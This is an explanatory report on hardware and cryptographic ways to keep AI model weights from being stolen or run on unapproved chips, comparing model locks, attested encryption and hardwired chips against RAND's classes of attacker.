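Their soft locks exploit differences in what chips do efficiently. For example, some chips save time and power by skipping weights that are zero. Developers take advantage of this by pruning a model, which means setting its least important weights to zero. Five of the ten accelerators that Clifford and colleagues compared in 2024 had circuits for skipping zeros.

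The sparsity lock makes a model work at one level of pruning and fail at another. To create it, the developer takes a finished model and trains it a little further, so as to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = L(f(x, p₁), y) + λ · (ε − L(f(x, p₂), y))²

- x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the correct answer.
- f(x, p) is the model's answer after pruning a share p of its weights.
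- p₁ is the authorized level of pruning and p₂ is the unauthorized one.
- L measures how wrong an answer is, with zero for a perfect one.
- ε is how wrong the developer wants the model to be at the unauthorized level.
- λ sets how much the second part of the formula counts compared with the first.

The first part shrinks as the model gets better at the authorized level. The second part is smallest when the model's error at the unauthorized level is exactly ε. Clifford and colleagues set λ to 1 and ε to 5. If L is cross-entropy, as is usual, an error of 5 means the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.7%. Random guessing among ten categories would give it 10%, so this training pushes the model to do worse than guessing.

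They tested the lock on several image classifiers and on BERT, an early language model with roughly 110 million weights. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and task | Unauthorized pruning | Accuracy when authorized | Change caused by the lock | Accuracy when unauthorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 kinds of picture | 25% | 93% | None | 10% |
| ViT-B, 100 kinds of picture | 25% | 93% | 2 points better | 1% |
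| BERT, judging whether a review is positive | 25% | 93% | None | 50% |
| BERT, judging whether two sentences match | 25% | 86% | None | 68% |
| ResNet-50, 102 kinds of flower | 5% | 76% | 10 points worse | 2% |

In most cases, authorized users lost little or no accuracy because of the lock, and everyone else got results about as good as guessing. The flower classifier lost ten points of accuracy even for authorized users, presumably because a model with 5% of its weights removed is so similar to the full one that it is hard to train the two to perform differently.

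The quantization lock applies the same idea to number formats. When the researchers converted a locked ResNet-18 from 16-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers, its accuracy fell from 90% to 28%. But the lock failed to separate two 8-bit formats. Accuracy dropped 41 points to 47% in the authorized format, and was only six points lower in the unauthorized one. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to tie a model to one company's chip, because competing chips often support formats of the same size. The researchers simulated the formats in 32-bit arithmetic rather than running the locked models on different makes of chip.

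A soft lock is even weaker against someone willing to accept a slower model. Clifford and colleagues measured how much a model slows down when software imitates the authorized chip's special circuits, using an Nvidia A6000 GPU and OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights. Imitating the sparse operations cut its speed from 4,692 tokens per second to 2,468, and imitating 8-bit integers cut it from 3,505 to 1,865. Both are slowdowns by a factor of about 1.9. The lock would be little more than an inconvenience to a small group that needed six suitable chips, because the group could get the same output from 12 unsuitable ones.

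Further training can also weaken the lock. For image models locked against 50% pruning, about five passes through the training data restored most of the lost accuracy. Models locked against 5% or 25% pruning never fully recovered in these tests. Clifford and colleagues estimate that removing a soft lock takes about as many resources as fine-tuning the model, if the attacker has suitable data. They recommend soft locks mainly for deterring casual misuse.

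### Hard locks

A hard lock scrambles the model's weights with a secret that comes from the chip. The authorized chip can produce the secret again each time it loads the model, so nobody has to store it. Clifford and colleagues call this secret a fingerprint and describe three kinds.

- **Clock fingerprint.** A program counts how many clock cycles the chip takes to add numbers repeatedly. Chips that share a design usually give the same count. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti and RTX 8000, for instance, are built around the same GPU and match exactly.
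- **Finite-precision fingerprint.** Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, and over a long calculation these differences add up to a recognizable error. The error is the same on every GPU of one model, but it changes when the software is updated.
- **SRAM fingerprint.** When a chip's fast memory (SRAM) powers up, each cell settles on 0 or 1 in a pattern that depends on tiny accidents of manufacture. This can identify a single chip.

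These locks are harder to break by guessing when more fingerprints are possible. A clock fingerprint contains at most 20 bits, which allows about a million possibilities. On the small model in the tests, checking each one took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time. A single processor could therefore check them all in about four days to five weeks, and many processors working in parallel would need far less time. An SRAM fingerprint can supply more than 256 bits, which allows too many possibilities for guessing to be practical.

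The slower figure comes from a precaution against guessing the key. With ordinary encryption, a wrong key produces weights that are obviously nonsense. Clifford and colleagues designed two alternatives in which a wrong key produces weights that look normal, so an attacker has to run the model to check each guess, which takes more computation for larger models.

In the tests, a ResNet-18 with the right fingerprint scored 95.4%, the same as the original, and with the wrong one it scored 10%, the score expected from random guessing among ten categories. Clifford and colleagues rate their five locks as follows.

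| Lock | Effect on unauthorized hardware | Cost of reverse-engineering | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Slower or less accurate | Moderate | Small |
| Quantization | Slower or less accurate | Moderate | Small |
| Clock fingerprint | Useless output | High | Moderate |
| Finite-precision fingerprint | Useless output | High | Moderate |
| SRAM fingerprint | Useless output | Infeasible | Small |

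These ratings apply to an attacker who has the locked model and knows its architecture but lacks the authorized chip. The locks are not meant to stop someone who has physical access to that chip or can deduce its secrets from side effects such as timing. Clifford and colleagues also warn that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and the right access could get around them. They intend the locks to complement encryption and other established protections.

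Proprietary chips would help by limiting who can get the authorized hardware. A clock lock tied to Nvidia's A100 would not stop anyone who can buy an A100. If the authorized chip never left one company's data centres, a thief would have no chip to measure. This advantage disappears once the company starts selling the chip, as Google now does with TPUs.

Locking a model to individual chips avoids that problem but requires a different copy for each chip. Locking Claude to the Trainium2 chips Anthropic uses would mean preparing a vast number of copies and replacing them as chips failed. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that minor chip revisions, ageing hardware and driver updates could all lock out legitimate users, and suggest building in some tolerance for these changes.

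### LLA: a key inside the accelerator

Locks can also rely on a secret that the manufacturer deliberately puts in the chip. In 2020, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), which trains a model around a key stored in trusted hardware. Without the key, some of the model's internal values have the wrong sign. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026) adapts the idea to large language models and can lock a finished model without retraining it.

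A language model is a stack of similar blocks. One step in each block expands the numbers that represent a token into a much longer list, often of 10,000 values or more, and multiplies that list by a table of weights. The model depends heavily on a few of these values, which are far larger than the rest. Li and colleagues cite a finding that suppressing six such outliers in Llama-7B did more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights.

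LLA finds the values that drive these outliers in one early block and shuffles them in an order set by a secret key. In simplified form:

output = (a · K) · (Kᵀ · W) = a · W

Here a is the long list of values and W is the original table of weights. K is a grid of zeros and ones that reorders the list, and Kᵀ reverses the reordering. The developer distributes Kᵀ · W, which is the original table with its rows reordered. K exists only in the chip, where a small locking module rearranges the values as they leave the arithmetic units. The two rearrangements cancel out, so the answer is correct. A chip without K multiplies values by the wrong rows of weights, and the errors carry through every later block.

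LLA also blends the outliers with other values before shuffling. Otherwise, an attacker could repair most of the model by finding the right places for a few important values.

The chip never needs to restore the original weights, so a company could publish the locked file and still control who can use it. According to Li and colleagues, a chip with the key inside would serve as a licence for the owner's present and future models.

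LLA was tested on four language models with 4 to 8 billion weights. HPNN made these models only slightly worse in most settings, whereas LLA made all four unusable. A 7,168-bit key, which covers 2,048 values, added less than 0.1% to the computation.

The team also tried to recover the key with an automated search that had access to a working copy's outputs. When LLA protected only 256 values, the search put up to 86% of them back in the right place. With 8,192 protected values, it restored at most 38%. These results are encouraging, but each attempt had only two hours on one workstation GPU, and a government or rival developer could use far more time and hardware. Li and colleagues also concede that an attacker with enough computing power might train a replacement for the locked block. That block contains all the key bits, so the rest of a stolen model would be intact.

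All the experiments ran on an ordinary Nvidia GPU, so none tested an accelerator with a locking module. Adding the module to a real chip would require the chip designer's cooperation. LLA suits chips built around the kind of arithmetic grid that TPUs have, so Google could presumably add one to a future TPU, but Anthropic would need its suppliers to agree.

### Encrypting the weights and checking the chip

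The other approach leaves the model unchanged and controls who can decrypt it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security firm Pattern Labs, explains how this can work for a model's weights and architecture when the model's owner, the company running the machines, and the customer do not trust one another.

1. The model's owner encrypts them and stores the encrypted file. A key management service holds the key and has rules about when to release it.
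2. The machine that will run the model starts a small loading program inside a trusted execution environment. Even the machine's own operating system cannot read the memory there.
3. The hardware computes a short code, called a hash, that would change if anyone altered the program. It signs a document containing this code and a newly created public key. This is the attestation.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the code with that of the approved program.
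5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key with the new public key and sends it. Only the program inside the trusted environment can open it.
6. The program decrypts the model inside the protected area and starts answering requests.

A thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it, and a chip that fails the check never receives the key. The owner can approve a new type of chip by changing the rules and leaving the weights as they are. This would suit Anthropic's mix of hardware much better than a lock that depends on the quirks of one chip.

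However, the key service itself becomes a target, since anyone who can change its rules can give themselves access to the model. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient option, but the owner must then trust the provider and the security of its own account there. The owner can instead run the service on its own machines, which is harder to engineer, or inside the trusted environment, so that the key never leaves. RAND's two highest security levels for weights, meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states, effectively require keeping the key inside the trusted environment.

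The protected area has to include the accelerator too, because the accelerator does most of the computation. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, can receive encrypted weights, decrypt them in their own memory, and produce attestations. If an accelerator lacks these features, a protected area on the CPU can be extended to cover it, but data then travels between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight".

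These protections have limits even when the accelerator fully supports them. Researchers have broken some of them with physical access to the machine. The protections also cover a model only while it is answering requests, so the original weights and any backups need separate protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted copies once the encrypted ones are ready, or training the model inside a trusted environment from the start. Their paper is a guide to designing such a system and does not report that Claude runs on one.

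### How much does encryption slow a model down?

Encryption doesn't have to slow a model down much, judging by a test on one of Huawei's AI chips. Nvidia's system needs a trusted environment on both the CPU and the GPU. *GUARDAIN*, a project of Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, doesn't need one on the CPU. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues changed the firmware and software of Huawei's Ascend 910A so that the accelerator could protect itself from the computer it was plugged into.

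That computer handles only encrypted data. It copies the encrypted model and the customer's encrypted question into the accelerator's memory. The accelerator then cuts off the computer's access to this memory and checks that nobody has altered the list of operations. It decrypts the model and the question only after both steps, works out the answer, and encrypts it before letting the computer read it. This depends on a secret key that Huawei puts in the chip during manufacture and on a check at start-up that the firmware is genuine.

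For Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights, answers generally took less than 0.1% longer. For GPT-Neo, which has only 125 million weights, they took about 16% longer with an input of 50 tokens but only 0.91% longer with one of 2,000, because longer inputs increase the model's own work faster than the encryption work. Loading GPT-Neo took 50% to 71% longer, but that added only about 0.17 seconds.

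Dhar and colleagues believe the design would also work on GPUs and TPUs, since these receive their work as lists of tasks in much the same way, but they have not tested this. Their version also leaves the model's architecture visible, so a thief might learn about it even without being able to read the weights.

A bigger limitation is that the prototype protects only one chip at a time. A frontier model needs many, and a protected system would have to encrypt the traffic between them. In these tests, the Ascend 910A encrypted at most about 6 gigabytes per second, while its links to neighbouring chips can carry 60. Encrypting all the traffic this way would cut the links to about a tenth of their speed. Dhar and colleagues conclude that larger systems would need dedicated encryption circuits. Both Nvidia and a company that designs its own chips could add these.

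### What Google, Apple and Nvidia offer

Google has added protection to its TPUs since Clifford and colleagues found none on the TPU v4i in 2024. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini on TPUs for features that use personal data, such as the contents of a phone's screen. Starting with Trillium, the sixth generation of TPUs, Google uses what it calls a hardened TPU platform, with security properties "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment). Only approved software can run on these machines, and administrators cannot log in to them. Servers check one another's hardware and software before exchanging data over an encrypted connection.

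The system is meant to protect users' data, including from Google's own staff, and Google does not describe any lock on Gemini's weights. But the system already has much of what such a lock would need. A server receives a secret key only after passing the check on its hardware and software, and Google could presumably require the same check before releasing a key to Gemini's weights.

Apple moved in the opposite direction. It first built Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI on personal data, entirely on chips it designed. In June 2026 it extended the system to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres for its most demanding AI tasks. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says its core privacy requirements "remain exactly the same". The new version combines Nvidia's protected GPUs with Intel processors and Titan, a Google security chip that checks each machine as it starts up.

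Apple supplements these features with a permanent record of every piece of Google hardware in the system. To check the components that could do the most damage if tampered with, it uses security hardware from at least two independent makers. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections in the summer of 2026.

*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes a system that uses Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, although Google could have offered its own accelerators for this project. Apple may have chosen the GPUs for reasons unrelated to security, such as performance or availability. Even so, Apple has its own chips and strict requirements, and it judged that GPUs on general sale could meet those requirements.

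Google Cloud's other customers can get similar protection on Nvidia hardware. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced a preview of protected machines with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, and the general availability of protected H100s for projects in which several organizations share data without revealing it to one another. Customers in these projects can now have Intel check the environment before any keys are released, instead of relying on Google's check. Nvidia says the new Blackwell machines protect AI models as well as prompts and data.

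### Does the chip have to be proprietary?

Encrypted weights don't require a proprietary or unusually specialized chip. The specialized chips in the 2024 comparison lacked a trusted execution environment, but so did two GPUs, AMD's MI300 and Nvidia's older A100. Whether a chip had this protection depended on its maker choosing to build it in. Google's later additions to the TPU fit this explanation, since TPUs were already specialized and proprietary before they had such protection.

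A chip on general sale calls for an extra precaution. If a model's owner approved every genuine H100, someone else's H100 could pass the hardware part of the check, so the owner would need to approve individual chips or particular data centres. Apple's record of the hardware in its system shows that a company can track individual machines on a large scale. If only one company had the chip, approving the whole type would be enough, which is simpler but not fundamentally safer.

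Proprietary chips have a clearer advantage for LLA and for locks based on a chip's fingerprint. LLA requires a change to the chip's design, and most fingerprints are safe only while outsiders cannot get hold of the chip. A company that controls both the model and the chip is best placed to use these schemes. But no one else would be able to vouch for them, whereas Apple deliberately uses security hardware from more than one maker.

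### Would these schemes work on a frontier model?

Nobody has published a test of any of these locks on a frontier model.

| Scheme | Largest model tested | Cost on authorized hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Soft locks | BERT, about 110 million weights | No extra computation |
| Fingerprint locks | ResNet-18, over 10 million weights | 0.3 to 2.7 seconds when loading |
| LLA | 8 billion weights | Under 0.1% more computation with a 7,168-bit key |
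| GuardAIn | 13 billion weights | Generally under 0.1% more time per answer for Llama models |

A model with a trillion weights would be about 77 times larger than the largest of these. Some of the schemes may scale well. Li and colleagues point out that larger models tend to have more outliers, which should make LLA more effective. The time needed to unscramble a fingerprint lock should grow in proportion to the number of weights. At the speeds in the table, one processor would take between about seven hours and three days to unscramble a trillion weights, but a company could divide the work among hundreds of processors and write faster code.

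Soft locks are harder to predict. They require further training of the whole model, and the tests measured only a single skill, such as recognizing flowers. A frontier model has thousands of skills, and a developer would have to preserve all of them for paying customers while ruining most of them for everyone else. The failure between two 8-bit formats suggests that this could fail badly.

Encryption with attestation is much closer to everyday use. Google's private service already runs its latest Gemini models on attested TPUs, although Google describes this as protection for users' data. Google Cloud also lets organizations that have to keep their data on their own premises run Gemini in their own data centres, on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rather than Google's TPUs. Nvidia says that Blackwell's confidential computing features help make this possible. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google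 Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* reports that these features protect Gemini itself from unauthorized access, as well as the customer's data. This is the closest public example of a leading model that depends on approved chips to keep its weights secret.

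## What changes when the model is wired into the chip?

When a manufacturer builds a model's weights into a chip's circuits, the machine that runs the model doesn't need a weight file, so there is none for an intruder to copy. But the chip can run only that model, and nobody can fully replace it later. The best-known example is HC1, a chip from Taalas, a Toronto startup that AMD now owns. It carries Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta with 8 billion weights.

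### How weights become wiring

An ordinary accelerator repeatedly fetches its weights from memory, and its circuits must be able to multiply any two numbers. A circuit that only multiplies by one fixed number can be much simpler. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Fang Li, 2025) gives the example of 0.375, which is a quarter plus an eighth. In binary, dividing by four or eight just shifts the digits, which wires can do without logic gates. The circuit then needs only a single adder, or about 16 logic gates, compared with 250 for a general multiplier.

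Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, use the routes of the wires themselves to store the weights. They designed a system for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, whose four-bit weights can take only 16 values. Many inputs therefore share a weight, and the chip can add those inputs together before multiplying. With weights of 3, 5 and 3, for example:

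3x₁ + 5x₂ + 3x₃ = 3(x₁ + x₃) + 5x₂

Each of the 16 weight values has its own region of the circuit, and a wire carries each input to the region for its weight. A weighted sum of 2,880 inputs then takes 16 multiplications instead of 2,880.

Taalas keeps the details of its circuit secret, but its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, said in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* that a single transistor stores a four-bit weight and multiplies by it. The weights are in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes when it makes the chip. Rewritable memory next to it holds data the model has computed from the conversation so far.

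*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) points out that hardwiring the model doesn't remove the work of consulting those notes for every new token. Li's design leaves that job to an ordinary processor next to the chip. He estimates that a laptop's processor would limit the whole system to 10 to 20 tokens per second, although the connection between the processor and the chip could support more than 100.

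### Why a new model needs only a few new layers

A factory makes a chip in layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above, and prints the patterns through plates called photomasks. Liu and colleagues estimate that a full set of masks for an advanced chip costs about $30 million. They calculate that giving every weight in GPT-OSS 120B its own circuit would take more than 200 different sets and cost about $6 billion.

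Their solution is to put the weights only in a few of the upper metal layers. The system needs 16 chips, each with a different part of the model, but all 16 share 60 of the 70 mask layers. Liu and colleagues estimate one-off costs of $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later set of weights. The lower figure assumes that only the weights change. A model with a different architecture would probably require more redesign.

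Only two of the 100-plus layers in Taalas's chip change from one model to the next, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Bajic says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that Taalas can turn a model it has never seen before into hardware in two months. Taalas's vice president of products, Paresh Kharya, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting customized chips for it in reasonable volumes.

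### What has Taalas measured?

Most published figures for hardwired models come from the companies and researchers who designed them, and several are for chips that nobody has made.

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| HC1's size | 815 mm², with 53 billion transistors, on TSMC's 6-nanometre process | Company specification |
| HC1's speed | About 17,000 tokens per second for one user | Measured by Taalas |
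| HC1's power use | About 200 watts per card | Company statement |
| HC1's cost to build | One-twentieth of the leading alternative's | Company claim |
| Time from weights to chip | Two months | Company claim |
| Speed of GPT-OSS 120B on 16 hardwired chips | 249,960 tokens per second in total | Simulation by Liu and colleagues |
| Cost of a hardwired 7-billion-weight model | $165 per unit if a factory makes at least 100,000 | Estimate by Li |

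The claim about HC1's speed has the best support. Taalas opened a public chatbot that runs on the chip, and *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor who helped evaluate and quantize the model, confirms the figure. The paper reports about 2,000 tokens per second for the same model on Cerebras's chips and 600 on Groq's.

HC1 runs a compressed version of the model, though. To fit it on one chip, Taalas cut the weights to a mixture of three and six bits, and a three-bit weight can take only eight values. Bajic acknowledges that the answers are somewhat worse than on GPUs, and the contractor says the effect on quality is clear. The second generation, HC2, uses a standard four-bit format.

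Taalas also published results for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. The Next Platform guessed that this took around 35 cards. But HC1 holds 8 billion weights, so the model would fill 84 of them. The guess is a much better fit for HC2, which Taalas expects to hold up to 20 billion weights. HC2 did not yet exist, so the DeepSeek results were probably a projection.

The academic figures need even more caution. Liu and colleagues completed a detailed layout and say their system would be 5,555 times as fast as an Nvidia H100. That implies the H100 produces only 45 tokens per second, which looks like its speed for a single conversation, while the figure for their own system is a total for up to 216 simultaneous conversations on 16 chips. The real advantage is probably much smaller. Li's simulation suggested that his simplified multipliers would take up about a fifth of the usual circuitry,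 but they took up a little over half when he tested them on a reprogrammable chip. He also concedes that the wiring could take more room than he assumed, in which case the 7-billion-weight model would need more than twice as much silicon and his $165 estimate would be too low.

### AMD's purchase of Taalas

AMD announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas, and completed the purchase on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions, as 박 (2026) reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. Taalas had spent only $30 million on its first product.

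AMD (2026) plans to add the technology to its accelerator range and to build systems that combine it with its GPUs. AMD does not intend the hardwired chips to replace those GPUs, according to *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (Lilly, 2026). Like the makers of programmable inference chips such as Jalapeño, AMD cites performance and efficiency as its reasons. It doesn't mention protecting models from theft in its announcement.

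Before the sale, Taalas said it would deploy a frontier model on HC2 in the winter of 2026. In its announcement, AMD named no such model and no developer that has ordered one. At 20 billion weights per chip, a model with a trillion weights would need 50 chips, each with different wiring. Kharya put the number for very large models at "few tens of chips", so Taalas evidently thinks this is practical, but a public demonstration with 8 billion weights on one chip is on a far smaller scale.

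### What can still change after manufacture?

SiliconANGLE says that a finished Taalas chip runs the model it was built for "and nothing else". This is true of the base model, but Taalas does allow two kinds of adjustment. Customers can change the size of the context window, which is how much text the model can take into account at once. They can also fine-tune the model with low-rank adapters, or LoRAs, which are small tables of extra weights that the chip keeps in its rewritable memory. The adapter's contribution is added to the result from the fixed weights:

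y = W · x + B · (A · x)

W is the original table of weights, which is part of the circuit. A and B make up the adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 17 million weights. A typical adapter might have 16 rows in A and 16 columns in B, for a total of about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as in W.

A developer could use an adapter to correct some faults, for instance by training the model to refuse a type of request that it used to answer. The developer could not rely on an adapter to remove a dangerous ability completely, because the original weights would remain in the chip. An owner who can load any adapter onto the chip can also try to train the refusals away. And a thief can copy an adapter like any other data.

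### What would a thief find?

Someone who breaks into an ordinary server over the internet may be able to copy the model's weights. On a server with hardwired chips, the intruder could send prompts to the model for as long as the break-in lasted, but would find no file of its base weights to copy. Stealing the model would require removing the hardware, which for a large model means a full set of different chips. The operator would be much more likely to notice missing hardware than a copied file.

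The chips would also be less useful to a thief than GPUs. A stolen or smuggled batch of HC1s can run Llama 3.1 8B, with or without adapters. It can't run stolen weights from another model or train a new one, while GPUs can do both.

Nobody has established how hard it would be to recover a model's weights from a chip. Li estimates that it would cost more than $50,000, compared with $2,000 for copying a model stored as software, and he acknowledges that his design has weaknesses that need fixing. Even if the estimate is right, $50,000 would deter a hobbyist but not a rival company or a government, because training a frontier model costs far more. HC1 shows that a hardwired model can be very fast, but it provides no evidence about how well a chip protects the weights. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the model it runs, so there is little reason to extract them from the chip.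 Bajic says Taalas chose the model partly because it was openly available.

A thief might not need the chip, because the original weights remain a target, as they do with an encrypted model. The developer has good reasons to keep them, such as training adapters or running the same model on GPUs. Hardwiring adds to the risk because the developer has to share the weights, or a design made from them, with other companies. For HC1, Taalas designed the chip and TSMC manufactured it. Bajic writes that Taalas also relies on "external partners" to keep its own team small. The layout of the customized layers contains every weight in another form, so each company that handles the layout would need to guard it as carefully as the developer guards the original weights.

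A developer might accept giving the model's files to a chip designer and a factory if the alternative were to have usable copies in dozens of data centres. It would have fewer places to protect, and the designer and factory could delete the files once production ended. But if the developer also kept serving the model on GPUs, it would have both sets of risks.

### A fixed model is harder to fix or withdraw

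How much this matters depends on who has the chip. A developer that keeps it in a data centre can still filter requests, close accounts, or switch the model off. Very high speeds could make filtering harder. HC1 can produce about 30 pages of text per second, according to *How Taalas "prints" LLM onto a chip?* (2026), so a filter that runs on slower hardware might have to delay the answers or check them after the user has seen them.

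Replacing a flawed model would also cost far more than it does now. Anthropic could fix Claude's 2025 faults on TPUs in software, without replacing the chips or changing the weights. Fixing a serious fault in hardwired weights would require new chips, which would take at least two months to make even on Taalas's schedule. If Liu and colleagues' cost estimates rose in proportion to the number of weights, updating a trillion-weight model would cost about $370 million. That cost would put a company under pressure to keep using the old model and hope that adapters and filters were enough.

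Once someone buys a product containing the chip, the developer loses most of its control. *AI baked into silicon* suggests hardwired models for AI glasses and other wearable devices, where they would save battery power and work without an internet connection, but notes that buyers would be stuck with the model that came with the device. The developer could not see what an offline device was doing or stop it by closing an account. It could offer to exchange faulty devices, as carmakers do, but someone using one to plan a crime would have no reason to send it in.

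Selling such a chip is still less risky than publishing the weights. People can copy published weights without limit and retrain them however they like, whereas a factory has to make each hardwired chip, and the chip's base weights can't be changed. The difference hardly matters for a weak model like Llama 3.1 8B. But if a model could help with serious cyberattacks, a million offline copies would be dangerous even if nobody could make more.

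The manufacturer could regain some control by designing the chip to accept only adapters that the developer has signed, or to stop working unless it regularly receives permission to continue. Hardwiring alone provides neither feature, and a manufacturer could also build the permission requirement into a GPU.

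## Which thefts and misuses would a chip restriction prevent?

A chip restriction would mainly stop thieves who can copy a model's weights but can't get approved chips or find a way to run the model without them. It would probably stop most lone hackers and, if the weights are encrypted, many criminal groups. It would not stop an employee who already works on the approved machines, and a capable state could probably overcome all but the strongest restrictions. Nor would it have prevented the best-known recent cases of AI misuse, because none of them depended on stolen weights.

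### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND's 2024 study of weight theft drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists. It sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, uses the same classes.

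| Class of attacker | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
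| Leading state hackers | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| Top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | A handful of operations by the most capable states |

Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3, for example, can probably keep out crime syndicates and insiders. SL3 requires two independent layers of protection, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being.

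These levels are now becoming formal standards. In May, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposed one for the highest level. The agenda for a July workshop on data centre security at NIST, the US standards agency, lists one talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and another on protecting data centres against states (NIST, 2026).

AI is making the boundaries between the classes less clear by helping weaker attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarizing Anthropic's first year of misuse reports, writes that AI has let people with little skill work at the technical level of far more capable attackers. So $10,000 may well buy a more dangerous operation now than it did when RAND drew up its classes.

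### An opportunistic thief

A chip restriction does little to stop a lone hacker from obtaining the file. Preventing that theft depends on ordinary security, such as encrypted storage, guarded data centres and strong login checks, all of which RAND expects by SL2.

Running the model is harder. The trillion-weight model described earlier needs at least six chips, which would cost about $240,000 at $40,000 each, or 24 times the $10,000 budget RAND assumes for a professional opportunist. Renting chips is much cheaper. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, $10,000 would pay for two billion tokens, although a thief running a single copy would get far fewer because large services run models much more efficiently. Lack of skill would probably stop more of these thieves than lack of money, and coding agents are reducing the skill needed.

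The thief could also publish the weights, as someone did with LLaMA. Even if the thief couldn't adapt the model, one skilled downloader could do so and share the software with everyone else. A model protected only by its unusual software could therefore spread widely within weeks. Encrypted weights would be useless to anyone who downloaded them unless someone obtained the key.

### An insider with access to authorized machines

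A chip restriction would not stop someone who works on the approved machines from misusing the model there, because they would be using genuine chips and approved software. Such an insider may even be able to run the model at a scale that few outside thieves could afford, since the developer has already paid for the hardware. The main protections against this misuse are usage limits, logs and alert colleagues.

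Encryption can help against an insider who wants to take the weights away, but only if that person never handles a readable copy and cannot approve new machines. RAND's main remedies at SL3 are to give fewer people access and to require them to use software that doesn't let them copy the weights. RAND also recommends requiring more than one person to authorize sensitive actions. A developer could apply that rule to the service that releases the model's key, so that no single employee could add a machine to the approved list.

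Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to something like the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The cut would be especially hard for a company that runs one model on four kinds of chip in several clouds, because each platform needs its own engineers.

An insider may also act for a criminal group or a state. RAND's list of threats includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate in the company. In these cases the insider only has to obtain the weights, and whether the group or state can use them depends on its own chips and skills.

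### A criminal group that rents GPUs

A group of ten professionals with several months to work has a better chance of stealing the weights, and can then rent hardware to run them. Ordinary Nvidia GPUs could run an unencrypted copy of Claude or GPT.

Suppose instead that the developer ran the model only on its own chips, and that GPUs were five times less efficient at running it. Matching the output of six suitable chips would then take 24 extra GPUs. Buying them would cost $960,000, almost as much as the $1 million that RAND allows for the entire theft. Renting would spread the cost, and a group that could wait longer for answers would not need the extra GPUs. Encryption is a much bigger obstacle, because if the owner had approved individual machines or data centres, rented GPUs would fail its check even if they were the same type as the approved ones.

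A restriction could also make stealing a model less profitable. A group with a usable copy could sell it many times over, sell unfiltered access to it, or demand a ransom for not publishing the weights. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports research suggesting that cybercriminals are shifting from locking up victims' data to stealing it. A threat to publish a model that nobody else can run would be worth little. Even a weak restriction would hurt a group that wanted to serve thousands of paying customers, since needing five times as much hardware would reduce its profit.

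The restriction deters criminals only if they know about it and believe it works. Some might steal an encrypted model anyway and look for a buyer, such as a state that hopes to obtain the key later.

### A state with its own chips and engineers

A restriction based on software or efficiency would hinder states less than other attackers. Ten million dollars, the largest budget RAND assumes for an operation by leading state hackers, would buy 250 chips. Even with the fivefold penalty, that is enough to run eight copies of the trillion-weight model at full speed. A state that wanted the model for military research or hacking could therefore run it once its engineers had adapted the software. To offer the model to its whole population, it would need closer to the 300,000 chips calculated earlier for a large service, and a shortage of chips might delay it for years.

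RAND also warns against judging what states can do by the apparent price of an attack. States reuse tools and infrastructure built up over many years, so another theft costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. The most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 operations a year at the $10 million level.

Encryption forces a state to obtain something besides the file, such as the key, an unencrypted original or control of an approved machine. How much that would slow a determined state is uncertain. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They disagreed much less about protection against weaker attackers.

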